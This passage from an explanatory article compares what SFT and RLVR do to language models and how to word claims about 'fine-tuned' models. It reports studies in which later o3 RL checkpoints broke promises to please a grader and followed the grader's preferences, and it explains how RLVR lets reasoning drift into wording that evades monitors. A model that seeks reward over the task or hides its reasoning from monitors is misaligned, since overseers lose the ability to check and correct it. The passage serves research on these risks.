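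The checkpoints came from a reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's o3 that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training.

| Checkpoint | Promise broken when the grader rewards completion | Promise broken when the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Another part of the study makes it less likely that the late checkpoint simply absorbed the documents more thoroughly. In 14 coding evaluations, the researchers gave the grader different preferences from users or developers on trivial points of style, such as whether to use double quotes. Later checkpoints followed the grader's preference more. When the documents described a disagreement between two other parties, the models' behaviour changed comparatively little over the run.

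The trend was stronger on some evaluations than on others, and the results are not from the version of o3 that OpenAI released. The study also compares smaller and larger amounts of reinforcement learning, without including an SFT-only model. It still concerns a change that researchers couldn't observe by studying SFT alone, because in SFT no grader scores the model's own attempts.

An independent study, *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026), applied the method to Olmo 3, whose developers published checkpoints from before and after RLVR, and did not replicate the effect. The study was a project for a training course and covered one family of models, so it is weak evidence about o3, but it does count against the broad claim that RLVR makes models seek reward. OpenAI's run was presumably much larger and more varied, and either difference could have affected the result.

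In *Physics of RL*, a toy mathematical model, reward-seeking could start out very rare and still dominate by the end of training if the training was diverse enough.

Suppose a training run spreads 10,000 updates evenly over 100 environments. Only 100 updates can reinforce a trick that works in a single environment, while all 10,000 can reinforce a habit of working out what the grader rewards. With two environments, 5,000 updates could reinforce a trick that works in only one of them.

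But doing the task as intended also works in many environments, so variety alone doesn't explain why training would favor reward-seeking. Reward-seeking would need another advantage, such as graders that sometimes reward the wrong thing. Højmark and colleagues point out that when graders are accurate, both strategies can score equally well, in which case training can't remove the one the developer doesn't want.

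Researchers still discuss such questions mostly with qualitative arguments. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) offers a way to test them with Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more or less common. The aim is to find the pressures that favour misaligned traits, so that developers can deal with the cause.

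### Reasoning that becomes hard to read

Reinforcement learning can also change the language in which a model reasons. Researchers have seen reasoning models drift into odd, apparently nonsensical wording. Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, proves that RLVR permits such drift without limit, while SFT does not. SFT compares every token with an example, so strange wording raises the loss. RLVR usually checks only the final answer, so it rewards any wording that leads to the right one.

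RLVR permits unlimited drift but doesn't always cause it. In Koller's experiments, drift arose when a model was learning new kinds of reasoning, but not when training drew out behaviour the base model already had. Drift matters for safety because developers read a model's reasoning to catch misbehaviour. A monitor that works on an SFT-only model, which reasons in ordinary prose, may fail on a model that has learned hard new tasks through RLVR.

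Many developers, including those of Magistral and GLM-5, leave a drift penalty out of RLVR, according to Lambert, though it might seem the obvious remedy. Koller also proves that limiting language drift limits the expected reward, and concludes that developers at the frontier can't make reasoning easier to monitor without losing some performance. How large that loss would be in practice is a separate question, and a small one might be worth accepting.

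### Which stage makes models less human-like?

Some studies test more than SFT but run into a different problem. In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) tested how well language models predict what people do in psychological experiments. They collected transcripts from 208,021 participants, with almost 26 million responses, and measured the probability that each model assigned to those responses.

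Base models did better than their post-trained versions in almost every direct comparison. The average gap was 0.11 standard deviations for instruction-tuned models, 0.14 for reasoning models and 0.07 for vision models. These gaps are small, but they have grown. For instruction-tuned Qwen models, the gap rose from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5.

Binz and colleagues can't attribute this to a particular stage of post-training, because they compare the base model with the finished one and any stage in between could be responsible. The labels "instruction-tuned", "reasoning" and "vision" describe what a model is for, and each kind may have been through SFT, preference learning and reinforcement learning. They suggest that RLHF pulls models away from modelling human language, and that training for correct reasoning overwrites human biases. Both ideas are plausible, but the comparison doesn't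 test either.

They tested whether post-trained models are poor at matching the variety of human behaviour only because their answers are more predictable. Predictability can't be the whole explanation, because the post-trained models were also worse at picking the response a person chose.

Their result for Centaur, a model fine-tuned on data from such experiments, shows that the title is too broad. On tasks outside its training data, Centaur was 0.28 standard deviations more human-like, a larger effect than any of the average losses. So training after pre-training can make a model more or less human-like, depending on what the model is rewarded for or trained to imitate. It would be more exact to say that developers' usual post-training makes models less human-like.

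Finding which stage causes the loss would require checkpoints saved between stages. Olmo 3's developers have published some for their model family, one of the three in the study. Running the same test on those checkpoints would show whether the loss appears before or during RLVR, at least for that family.

### What to ask of a model card

A model card is the document in which a developer describes a model and its training. The word "post-trained" or "fine-tuned" in a card settles very little, and a reader who wants to know what a result applies to should look for answers to these questions:

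- Which checkpoint did the training start from, and had that checkpoint already had post-training?
- Did pre-training or mid-training include example conversations or agent trajectories?
- Which methods did the developer use, and in what order?
- Who wrote the text the model learned from: people, another model or the model itself?
- If another model wrote it, had that model been through reinforcement learning?
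- What graded the model's own attempts, and did the grader see the reasoning or only the result?
- At which stages did the developer include safety data?
- Did the developer merge or distil other models into this one?
- Has the developer released checkpoints from between the stages?

Few model cards answer all of these questions. A missing answer is a reason to make a narrower claim, because a model may have been trained with reinforcement learning even if its card doesn't mention it.

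### How to word a claim about "fine-tuned" models

The safest wording names the two models that somebody compared and the training that separated them.

| Models compared | What the result can support |
|---|---|
| A base model, before and after SFT | SFT on this data caused the change |
| A base model and the assistant its developer released | Post-training as a whole caused the change, at no known stage |
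| A released assistant, before and after more SFT | Further SFT changed a model that was already post-trained |
| One model, before and after an RLVR stage | That RLVR stage caused the change |

The third row covers a great deal of safety research. Cao and colleagues, for example, applied harmless SFT to chat models that developers had already finished training. They found that further SFT on varied instructions weakened refusals in most of the chat models tested. Shortening this to "fine-tuning removes refusals" would suggest that any fine-tuning has this effect, from any starting point, and would leave out which models and data a developer should worry about.

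Claims about a single model with several checkpoints should also name the checkpoint. Nemotron 3 Ultra's SFT checkpoint scored 4.8 for non-hallucination, while the final model scored 78.7, so "Nemotron 3 Ultra hallucinates" is close to the truth for the SFT checkpoint but misleading for the final model.
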